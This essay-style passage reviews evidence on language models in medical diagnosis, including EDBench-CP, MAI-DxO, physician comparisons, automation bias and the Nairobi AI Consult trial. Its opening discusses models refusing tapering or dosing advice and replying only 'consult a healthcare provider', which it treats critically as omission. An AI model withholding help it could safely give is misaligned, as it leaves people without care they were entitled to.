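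The argument against withholding the advice is that this patient may have no supervised alternative. Gringras points out that the tapering advice is already in a free manual, and that people with the least access to doctors may also be the least likely to sound like professionals. If they are sent back to services they cannot reach, they can still run out of tablets, even though they are protected from a bad tapering schedule.

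A model can refuse to give one detail and still be useful. In one of IatroBench's control scenarios, a person with high blood sugar asks exactly how many units of insulin to inject. The model should not give a number, because the dose depends on information it doesn't have. Four models declined and explained why. Llama 4 declined and told the person to consult a healthcare provider, and its response received an omission score of 3. Similarly, a model unwilling to write a taper schedule could still explain how to get a short bridging prescription and which symptoms require emergency care. This seems the better default, although it would not help a patient who cannot get the prescription.

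### How would physicians have answered?

Neither study had a separate group of physicians answer the same messages. Three physicians set the urgency levels for the ChatGPT Health test, but their ratings do not show how many other physicians would have sent the asthma patient to an emergency department. Many physicians might also refuse to write a taper schedule for a stranger online.

Patients' own judgment is another useful comparison. In the studies covered by *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, laypeople chose the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time on average, and language models 58% to 70%. A chatbot that is worse than a doctor might still be better than no advice, but overall accuracy does not show whether chatbots or laypeople miss more emergencies.

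*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five older models with ten physicians on the same cases, some of which were patients' posts on Reddit. The models and physicians decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed an in-person visit, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%, but most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. When the researchers rewrote messages in more emotional or colloquial language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

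This comparison favours the physicians, because the answer key was the majority vote of three of them. At least two of the three always matched the majority, so their average accuracy could not fall below 67%. The comparison also provides little evidence about emergencies, because a "visit" could be to a clinic or an emergency department. Telling the patient with ketoacidosis to see a doctor within two days would have counted as correct.

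OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a study closer to the missing experiment. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians compared these replies with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer red flags and fewer necessary referrals than the physicians who wrote replies. This is encouraging, but OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and emergencies are presumably rare in a representative sample. Giving the asthma and ketoacidosis messages to a few dozen independent physicians would cost little and would show how many of them would also have advised waiting.

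## From written cases to real patients

Whoever writes a case vignette has already done part of the diagnosis. The writer has chosen which of the patient's answers matter, included the tests that proved useful, and usually knows what the patient had. If the patient had an aortic dissection, the vignette will probably mention that the pulse was weaker in one arm. In an emergency department, someone has to think to check both arms to find this out.

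Patient histories in hospital records can include information that nobody had when the patient arrived. For EDBench-CP, the benchmark of emergency patients with chest pain, Wu, Yang and colleagues needed each history as it stood on arrival. The only written histories were in discharge summaries, which doctors complete once they know the outcome, so the researchers used a language model to remove anything that doctors could not have known yet. The model removed test results from about 90% of the 9,302 histories and a diagnosis from about half.

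The details a vignette writer chooses can also point to the answer, though less obviously. Physicians and models are therefore both likely to score higher on vignettes than on patients whose histories nobody has sorted, so it is hard to predict whose scores would fall more with those patients.

### Does a text-only test handicap physicians?

A physician at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and sweating, and hear them struggle to finish a sentence. A written test omits these signs and keeps the kind of information that language models handle best. Brodeur and colleagues accept that their study covers only text, and they cite evidence that current models are worse at reasoning about images and other inputs. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, makes the same objection, that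 there was no imaging, no ECG and no patient to look at.

The comparison is fair because physicians and models read the same text, and a model that names the right disease more often has made better use of the notes. But this doesn't show which would do better with the patient in the room, where the physician would gain information that a text-only model would not.

The handicap may be smaller than it appears, because clinicians wrote the notes after seeing the patient, so every reader gets observations such as "looks unwell". The tests are therefore poor evidence of how a model would perform without clinicians, when nobody would have examined the patient or written the notes. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out in the same collection that the emergency department experiment tested second opinions, not real-time decisions or patient management.

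Giving models images has not yet solved the problem, at least for the models in EDBench-CP. Nine of them could read images, and EDBench-CP also tested these with the ECG tracing alongside its written report. For the 40 patients with the type of heart attack that an ECG is most expected to reveal, adding the tracing changed the result in 82 of 360 attempts, improving some answers and worsening others, and accuracy stayed at 45%.

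### Second opinions on 76 emergency patients

The emergency department experiment by Brodeur and colleagues used unedited hospital records, which removed one kind of help. OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians each listed up to five diagnoses for each of the 76 patients at three points. The table shows how often the list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it, with the number of patients in brackets.

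| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

o1's lead over Physician 1 fell from nine patients at triage to two at admission. Its lead over Physician 2 was 13 patients at triage, 15 at the next stage and nine at admission. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two moments but not at admission. They emphasize the result at triage, where information is scarcest and decisions are most urgent.

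However, the written test is also least like a physician's normal work at triage. Given a nurse's short note and vital signs, a physician would normally go and talk to the patient. By admission, the notes contain the history, examination and test results, so there is less to gain from seeing the patient. The narrowing gap could mean that o1 is especially good at reasoning from little information, or that physicians are especially hampered when they can't ask for more. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

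The blinding worked well. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%, so a preference for either style of writing can't explain much of the result. The graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, which makes individual scores unreliable but doesn't obviously favor either side.

Two physicians are too few to represent the profession, and both specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They note that emergency physicians mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, and only some of these decisions depend on naming the disease.

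The researchers also did not count dangerous misses separately. At triage, o1's list had nothing close to the true diagnosis for 25 patients, compared with 34 and 38 for the two physicians. Some of those 25 patients may have had heart attacks, or all of them may have had minor infections. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, criticizes the study for not analyzing where the model fails, for example among older patients or those with unusual symptoms.

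The dangerous diseases among these failures would be easy to count, but 76 patients are too few for a useful comparison. If 16% of them had a time-critical disease, as in EDBench-CP, that would be only 12 patients, and one extra miss would change the miss rate by eight percentage points.

### EDBench-CP: the model orders the tests

EDBench-CP is much larger and gives the model less help. A model first sees the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and history. It can then request an examination, an ECG, a blood draw or a scan, one at a time. Each request returns that patient's actual result and adds to the bill. After at most 20 steps, the model must submit a primary diagnosis and any secondary ones.

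One patient is a 55-year-old man with three weeks of chest pain that worsens when he walks or breathes in. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B first ordered a $15 ECG, which showed no clear sign of a heart attack. It then ordered a $45 blood draw to check his troponin. The level was too low to detect, but the same sample showed a D-dimer of 2,062, about four times the upper limit. D-dimer is a fragment that dissolving clots release, so the model concluded that it had to rule out a pulmonary embolism. A $281 CT scan showed clots in every lobe of his lungs, and the model reached the correct diagnosis at a total cost of $341.

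A vignette of this case would probably have included the D-dimer result and perhaps the scan. With the real patient, a model that stopped after the reassuring troponin result, or did not use the D-dimer result, would have missed the embolism.

Wu, Yang and colleagues report results for 400 of the 9,302 visits. They chose the 400 to cover 19 categories of diagnosis, so dangerous diseases are more common than in the full set. Of these patients, 139 had one of the time-critical diseases as their principal diagnosis. An answer for one of the 139 counts as a dangerous miss if it scores 1 or 2 out of 5. An answer that names the disease as a secondary diagnosis usually scores higher.

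The table shows the ten models without ECG images, in order of average score.

| Model | Average score (1–5) | Dangerous-miss rate | Median cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | 30.2% | $105 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | 24.5% | $374 |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 (medical) | 3.08 | 25.9% | $420 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 3.03 | 34.5% | $332 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.98 | 35.3% | $341 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.97 | 39.6% | $328 |
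| gpt-oss-20b | 2.91 | 37.4% | $425 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.86 | 40.3% | $419 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.82 | 36.0% | $389 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 2.73 | 45.3% | $326 |

The safest model missed 34 of the 139 dangerous diseases, and the least safe missed 63. The most accurate model, Qwen3.8-27B, missed 42, eight more than the second most accurate. Anyone choosing by average score would therefore have picked a model that missed dangerous diseases more often than two of its competitors did.

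Wu, Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not imply safety. This is true at the top of the table, although a difference of eight patients could easily be due to chance. Across all ten models, the two rankings agree quite closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.88, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the 139 patients count towards both measures. Average score seems useful for ruling out the weakest models but poor for choosing among the best.

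Neither the inclusion rate nor the dangerous-miss rate does much to discourage listing every possible diagnosis. The grading deducts a point for clearly wrong secondary diagnoses, but an otherwise perfect answer would still score 4 and count as correct.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the answers. An emergency physician with 12 years' experience also graded 400 of them, and the two gave exactly the same score only half the time. They were much closer on the rate of dangerous misses, which was 27.3% by Claude's grading and 29.5% by the physician's. The researchers had adjusted the grading instructions using these same 400 answers, so agreement on new ones might be lower. Still, clear misses of a dangerous disease appear easier to recognize than small differences in answer quality.

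### What the models lose by choosing their own tests

The researchers also ran every model on each patient with only the information from arrival, and again with the complete record. The difference between these scores is the most that a model could gain from the tests. Most models achieved between 40% and 80% of this gain when they had to choose the tests themselves. Qwen3.8-27B achieved 74%, and Gemma-4-31B only 27%, although Gemma did about as well as the best models with the complete record.

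This is a rough estimate of how much a vignette helps its reader. A ranking based on complete written cases would have placed Gemma near the top without showing how badly it chooses tests.

The effect is easy to see for pulmonary embolism. The models ordered a CT scan of the arteries in 77% of their attempts on these patients. They reached the correct diagnosis in 84% of the attempts with the scan and 44% of those without it. Models that ordered the scan had probably already suspected a clot, so the scan may not account for the whole difference. Wu, Yang and colleagues found that models often missed embolisms and dissections because they did not go on to order this scan when a heart attack seemed unlikely.

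Heart attacks were harder, partly because the diagnosis often depends on how troponin changes over several hours. In the failed cases, the models typically looked at one troponin result when three were available. One patient on dialysis had a troponin level 39 times the upper limit. Qwen3.8-27B attributed it to kidney disease and noted that a rising level would settle the question, but never ordered a second test. It then cited a normal result for a heart enzyme that nobody had measured, and diagnosed non-cardiac chest pain. Given the complete record, the same model correctly diagnosed a heart attack.

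Choosing tests better would not prevent every failure, because in 45% of the cases a model got wrong, it was also wrong when given the complete record. The most common of these errors were diagnosing a disease the patient did not have and focusing on one striking finding, such as an abnormal laboratory value, while neglecting the history.

EDBench-CP still differs from a real emergency department. The model receives the history in one block instead of through questions to the patient, and it can't treat the patient and observe the response. It can get results only for tests that the hospital ran. Depending on the model, between 11% and 60% of requests were for something that the record did not contain. These requests count against the model and return no result, even if the test was sensible. The reply also reveals that the hospital did not order the test, which hints that its doctors did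 not suspect the disease the test would detect.

More seriously, the records include only patients the hospital admitted. They exclude any patient a physician sent home with an undiagnosed dissection, and such patients are a large part of the reason to worry about dangerous misses. The hospital's final diagnosis is also the answer key, so any disease the hospital missed counts as absent.

### Four physicians on the same records

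Wu, Yang and colleagues asked four attending emergency physicians from a hospital in Hangzhou, China, to work through the same 400 visits, about 100 each. The physicians had the same actions and prices as the models. The researchers then removed 70 attempts in which the physician took fewer than two actions or finished in under 30 seconds. This left 307 patients, of whom 125 had a time-critical disease.

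The physicians missed 42 of the 125 patients, or 33.6%. The nine models that could read ECG images missed between 22.4% and 49.6% of the same patients. Four did worse than the physicians: Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Lingshu-32B and, by only one patient, Llama-4-Scout. Lingshu-32B is the only medical model of the four, although the paper's discussion mentions two.

The average hides large differences between the physicians. The table compares each of them with Qwen3.8-27B on the same patients.

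| | Patients with a time-critical disease | Missed by the physician | Missed by Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A | 23 | 6 (26.1%) | 10 (43.5%) |
| Physician B | 39 | 10 (25.6%) | 8 (20.5%) |
| Physician C | 24 | 12 (50.0%) | 5 (20.8%) |
| Physician D | 39 | 14 (35.9%) | 8 (20.5%) |
| All | 125 | 42 (33.6%) | 31 (24.8%) |

The model's overall lead of 11 patients could be due to chance. Much of it comes from Physician C, who also made 55 of the 70 attempts that the researchers removed. Without Physician C, the rates are 29.7% for the other three physicians and 25.7% for the model. Physician A missed fewer dangerous diseases than the model did. The physicians' results vary so much that choosing a different four could have reversed the comparison.

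The model's lead in accuracy is much larger. It was correct for 57.0% of the 307 patients, while the physicians were correct for 36.8%. It also spent a median of $105 per patient, compared with the physicians' $613. However, the cost difference partly reflects local practice. Scans are cheap and quickly available in the physicians' hospital, so it makes sense to order them early there, but EDBench-CP uses US prices.

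The physicians also worked in unfamiliar conditions. They read machine translations of American records in new software and wrote their diagnoses in Chinese, in the brief style of their department. The researchers translated these diagnoses into English and compared them with the American discharge diagnoses. Wu, Yang and colleagues therefore describe the results as a reference point and plan a larger study in which physicians from several hospitals work in their own language.

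For the mix of diseases in EDBench-CP, US estimates by Newman-Toker and colleagues give a rate of missed or delayed diagnosis of roughly 9%. The definitions differ, so the comparison is loose, but emergency physicians clearly miss these diseases less than 33.6% of the time at work, where they can examine the patient, repeat a test and ask a colleague.

The models' rates don't represent the best available systems either. All ten models have openly available weights and ran on the researchers' own servers, and the largest has 109 billion parameters. The study didn't test any of the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Those models may well miss fewer dangerous diseases, but scoring higher on written vignettes is not enough to show it, because choosing which tests to order is a large part of the difficulty of diagnosis.

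### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

A system can also be structured to guard against some of these mistakes. Microsoft's MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) makes one language model play five doctors who discuss a case. Microsoft first described it in 2025, in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. A new paper appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026, the same day as Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence*.

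The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes the five roles. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases. Another chooses up to three tests per round, preferring those that would distinguish between the leading possibilities. A third looks for evidence against the group's current view. A fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks the group's work.

In one example from the paper, a patient had fallen repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, concentrated on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums and lost teeth to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. It proposed scurvy, which a vitamin C test confirmed. The models in EDBench-CP often made the same mistake as GPT-5,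 following one finding and neglecting the rest, so a role devoted to raising objections might help them too.

The main test used the 304 Boston conferences that Microsoft had recast as step-by-step cases. According to a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), MAI-DxO was correct in 83% of cases, while physicians were correct in 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On a separate set of emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

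The conditions for physicians clearly affect the size of the lead. In the 2025 version, 21 generalists from the United States and Britain worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Access to references in the newer study narrowed the gap from 61 percentage points to 47. It might narrow further with specialists. 박 cites the technology site TechCrunch's point that the physicians compared were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals would give cases this difficult to specialists or a team. A group of physicians would also be a more natural comparison for a system that imitates a group.

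MAI-DxO's savings on tests are perhaps more useful than its lead over physicians. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 alone solved 78.6% of cases, with tests costing an average of $7,850 per case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* reports that MAI-DxO solved 79.9% for $2,397, less than a third of the cost, and that a more expensive configuration solved 85.5% for $7,184. For the 2026 version, 박 reports an estimated cost between a third and a half that of existing systems. These costs are simulated, but they show that a model can order far fewer tests without becoming less accurate.

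It is less clear whether MAI-DxO would miss fewer dangerous diseases. The role that keeps the list ranks diseases by probability and stops at three, so an aortic dissection with a 1% probability could easily rank fifth and be left off. The role that watches costs might also argue against the scan that would reveal it. None of the five roles is specifically assigned to ask which disease would be worst to miss. Adding such a role would be simple, but the benchmark in its 2025 form would not have rewarded it. Wu, Yang and colleagues note that the benchmark scores accuracy and cost but does not report missed time-critical diagnoses.

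The emergency department cases are better than the conferences for finding such misses, but Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO brings only limited gains in emergencies and that its results depend heavily on the underlying model. Much of MAI-DxO's 80% accuracy may therefore come from the language model rather than the simulated panel of doctors.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the evaluation was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans to compare the system's recommendations with physicians' in a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and 凤凰网 reports that patients will interact with the system directly. The same hospital treated the 76 patients in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment and supplied the records for EDBench-CP. Good results there would be encouraging,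 but researchers would still need to test the system in hospitals with different patients and record-keeping habits.

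## Whether physicians and AI catch each other's omissions

Hospitals that use language models for diagnosis usually keep a physician in charge. A common argument for the safety of this arrangement goes as follows:

1. The model will sometimes leave out a dangerous diagnosis.
2. A physician reviews the model's answer before anyone acts on it.
3. The physician will notice what is missing.
4. Therefore, the physician and the model together are safe.

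The test results for current models support the first premise, and a hospital can make the second true by policy. The third is doubtful because a physician can check a wrong recommendation on the page against what they know, but has to think of a missing one unprompted.

For example, a physician would notice that the plan for the man with back pain lacks an MRI only if they already suspected that something was pressing on his spinal cord. Physicians also make many of their own diagnostic errors by failing to think of a disease they know about.

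### Two readers who each miss 10%

Suppose a physician and a model each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If their errors are independent, 1% of dangerous cases (10% × 10%) are missed by both. If they miss exactly the same cases, that figure is 10%, and using both catches no more cases than using either alone.

Some cases are hard for everyone, so physicians' and models' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose one dangerous case in ten is atypical, and the physician and the model each miss 55% of the atypical cases and 5% of the others. Each misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the share of dangerous cases that both miss is 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or about 3.3%.

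A danger that only the model names also has to lead to action. If the physician acts on a share *a* of these warnings, the pair misses

both miss + (1 − a) × only the physician misses

| | Independent errors | Some cases hard for both | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 1% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Only the physician misses | 9% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Pair's misses if the physician acts on every warning | 1% | 3.3% | 10% |
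| Pair's misses if the physician acts on half | 5.5% | 6.6% | 10% |

The table assumes that the physician still notices everything they would have noticed alone. But a physician who reads a plausible list may stop looking for other diseases. If this happens in a share *d* of the cases that only the model misses, the model makes the physician safer only when

a × only the physician misses > d × only the model misses

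If the physician and the model are equally accurate, this simplifies to a > d, meaning that the physician must accept the model's correct warnings more often than they overlook a danger because the model didn't mention it.

### Measuring the overlap

Separate miss rates for physicians and AI do not measure how many misses they share. In EDBench-CP, Qwen3.8-27B missed dangerous diseases in 31 patients and the emergency physicians missed them in 42, but those 42 could include all of the model's 31 or none of them. The overlap would also depend on the physician, since individual miss rates varied widely.

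Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital measure how much its clinicians' errors overlap with a model's on its own cases before adopting the model. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without help. The model then answers the same cases, and evaluators count how often both were right, only the clinician was wrong, only the model was wrong, or both were wrong.

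In a worked example from Amoei and colleagues, a hospital audits 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of them, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The total error rates are therefore 9.5% for the clinician and 7.5% for the model. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, so the 1.5% observed is 2.1 times the expected rate. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if this ratio is above 1.2, with a stricter limit for cases that could end in serious harm.

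Such an audit would need to be very large. At these error rates, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass an audit of 1,000 cases only 3% of the time, because the confidence interval would usually extend beyond the limit. With 20,000 cases, they would pass 60% of the time. Few hospitals could have experts judge that many cases, let alone do so again after each major update to the model. Amoei and colleagues know of no published count like this from a hospital's own cases.

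The best available evidence comes from vignettes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five older models, including GPT-4, on 2,133 cases. When a model's five suggestions did not include the correct diagnosis, an individual physician still named it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. This is substantial help, but physicians did worse on these cases than they did overall, where they named the correct diagnosis 51% of the time.

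For the most accurate model, which missed 34% of cases, these figures imply that the model and an individual physician both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would have missed it in about 17%. Physicians could submit a single diagnosis while the models always gave five, which probably made the physicians' miss rate look worse. The study also counted every missed diagnosis, whether or not it was dangerous.

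*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with a clinical system called Doctorina and four general language models on 150 primary care cases. All five AI systems got the leading diagnosis wrong in eight cases, and in seven of those, so did every physician who answered. Some of these cases may have had too little information or a questionable answer key. But if the patient in such a case has a dangerous disease, asking another physician or AI system may not help.

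Physicians and models can also make the same error, because a model that relies on the physician's questions or notes cannot take into account a symptom the physician never asks about or writes down. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listened to physicians as they questioned simulated patients. When the assistant's suggestions were wrong and hidden from the physician, the physician's first diagnosis still matched one of them 38.8% of the time.

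### GPT-4 and 50 physicians in 2023

The best-known trial of physicians working with a language model, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It randomly assigned 50 physicians to use conventional resources either alone or with GPT-4. They had an hour to work through up to six unpublished vignettes, and o1-preview later scored 97% on the same six.

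The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, and scored an estimated 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may not have known how to prompt GPT-4 well. They propose training physicians or building good prompts into hospital software, but the trial tested neither idea. Fourteen of the 50 physicians had used a language model once or never, but those who used one more than monthly did not clearly benefit either. Their estimated gain was 5 points (confidence interval −7 to 16).

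### Trials in which the model helped

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), used the same vignettes and scoring to test 70 physicians and a customized GPT-4. The model gave its own analysis, compared it with the physician's, and commented on the disagreements. Physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the model after answering, and 85% when they saw its analysis first. The model alone averaged 87%.

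Everett and colleagues credit the customized design for the improvement over the 2023 trial. This is plausible, but their trial had no comparison group using an ordinary chatbot. Their physicians also had more experience with generative AI, with 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. According to the trial's 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, the 75% baseline came from the answers one group of physicians gave before consulting the model, so some of their rise to 82% may have come from looking at the case again.

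Physicians also did better with the live assistant in the simulated consultations, where their lists of up to three diagnoses included the correct one 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% without it. This comparison favors the assistant, because the physicians without it could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

Less experienced physicians may benefit most. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists from a model improved their diagnoses of rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. A review of many such studies, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that physicians with a model did not always do better than the model alone.

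These results are good evidence that a model can improve a physician's overall score, but weaker evidence that it reduces omissions, because a score can rise by seven points even if the physician misses just as many dangerous diseases.

### When the model's advice is wrong

Physicians can also do worse because they trust a model too much, which is called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six vignettes and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the vignettes.

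The physicians who could see flawed suggestions scored 73.3%, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points overall and 18.3 points for the leading diagnosis alone. These averages include the three vignettes with sound advice. If the errors had no effect on those, the overall difference on the flawed vignettes was about twice as large, or 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the gap appeared even though only about 70% of the physicians consulted the suggestions.

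The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. The live assistant may have had a similar effect. Physicians' first diagnosis matched its wrong suggestions 55.8% of the time when the suggestions were visible and 38.8% of the time when they were hidden, but this difference could be due to chance.

A physician can still see and question an inserted error. The closest evidence on omissions comes from medical imaging, where an unmarked scan may reassure the reader. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites evidence that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer, though it warns that the studies of such harms are small or have weak designs.

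The same review describes a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, in which breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. AI support evidently helped readers find more cancers than it caused them to miss. But mammogram readers look for one disease in a fixed set of images, whereas emergency physicians have to decide which diseases to look for.

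A direct test for diagnosis would be to delete a dangerous disease from a model's otherwise good list and count how many physicians add it back. Detecting a difference between 50% and 70% in how often they do so would take about 90 answers per group, or somewhat more if each physician answered several cases.

### AI Consult in the Nairobi clinics

The largest trial with real patients took place in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, and its results appeared in mid-2026. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often works without a physician nearby. A tool called AI Consult used GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during the visit. It showed green for no problem, yellow for a small problem and red for a critical one, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

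One of the officers, Vyonne Njeri, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his high heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. Through the stethoscope she heard a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home. The tool could catch this omission only because the boy's heart rate was in the notes.

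In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI tool. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients. Research assistants telephoned them after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of family physicians judged whether treatment had failed. Failure included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

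| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure, among adults assessed | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, although the raw rate was slightly higher. The mix of clinics probably explains part of this reversal, since one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of the other patients. The adjusted 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so a modest benefit is possible but unproven.

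AI Consult did improve the written record. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the panel more often judged the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. Agweyu and colleagues also cite an earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same clinics, which linked an almost identical tool to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors.

The trial did not measure missed serious illness well. Missed diagnoses counted as treatment failures, but the main result combined them with much milder problems, such as symptoms that did not clear up. The researchers excluded patients who needed emergency care on arrival. Two weeks is also too short for most missed cancers to be discovered.

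Co-author Bilal Mateen told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference because serious events were so rare. Another co-author, Alastair Denniston, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients recover with little treatment, so even much better decisions may barely change their outcomes.

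The trial gives clearer evidence on whether clinicians act on a model's warnings. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 716 cases, the panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified.

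Officers rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the 716 they followed some or all of it. An officer who follows only part of the advice can still omit the most important step. Physicians in the NOHARM study similarly left good recommendations from GPT-5.4, a much newer model, out of their own plans.

### Which should answer first?

In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish AI-first assistance, in which a physician reviews the model's answer, from AI-follow-up assistance, in which the physician judges first and the model then adds to that judgment. The argument from physician review assumes AI-first assistance.

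Whether the physician reads the model's answer before or after writing their own diagnoses could matter for the invented 58-year-old woman with sudden chest pain after a knee replacement. The model's answer mentions only lung conditions, and a physician who reads it first may find it convincing and order the lung scan it recommends. A physician who has already written "heart attack or pulmonary embolism" is more likely to order an ECG as well. Aortic dissection is on neither the physician's list nor the model's, so it is left out in either case.

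In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored about 9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who consulted it afterwards, which seems to favor letting the model go first. But the model alone scored nearly 90% on these vignettes, so physicians who saw its answer early mostly saw good advice. The trial therefore provides little evidence about cases in which the model omits a dangerous diagnosis, where letting it go first is most likely to do harm.

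The model was also a poor check when it went second, because it received the physician's answers together with the case. Although it was instructed to analyze the case independently first, its list repeated all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of 29 sampled cases, compared with 1 of 29 when it had not seen the physician's answers. A model that copies a physician's list is likely to leave out the same diagnoses. Software could prevent this by sending the model only the case, saving its answer, and then comparing the two lists.

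Having the physician answer first therefore seems better for catching omissions, as long as the model works from the case alone. Amoei and colleagues also recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before seeing the model's answer. Physicians may still rely too much on the model. In the trial, physicians improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after consulting the model, but made them worse in 12. One safeguard would be to let the model add dangerous diseases to the physician's list and require the physician to give a reason from the case before removing any.

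When the clinician and the model disagree, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to a second clinician who has seen neither answer. A large hospital might be able to do this for its most dangerous cases. Checks have to be much quicker in the Nairobi clinics, where Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to call on. The alert about the infant gave one abnormal finding and one action to take, and she needed only a stethoscope to follow it up.
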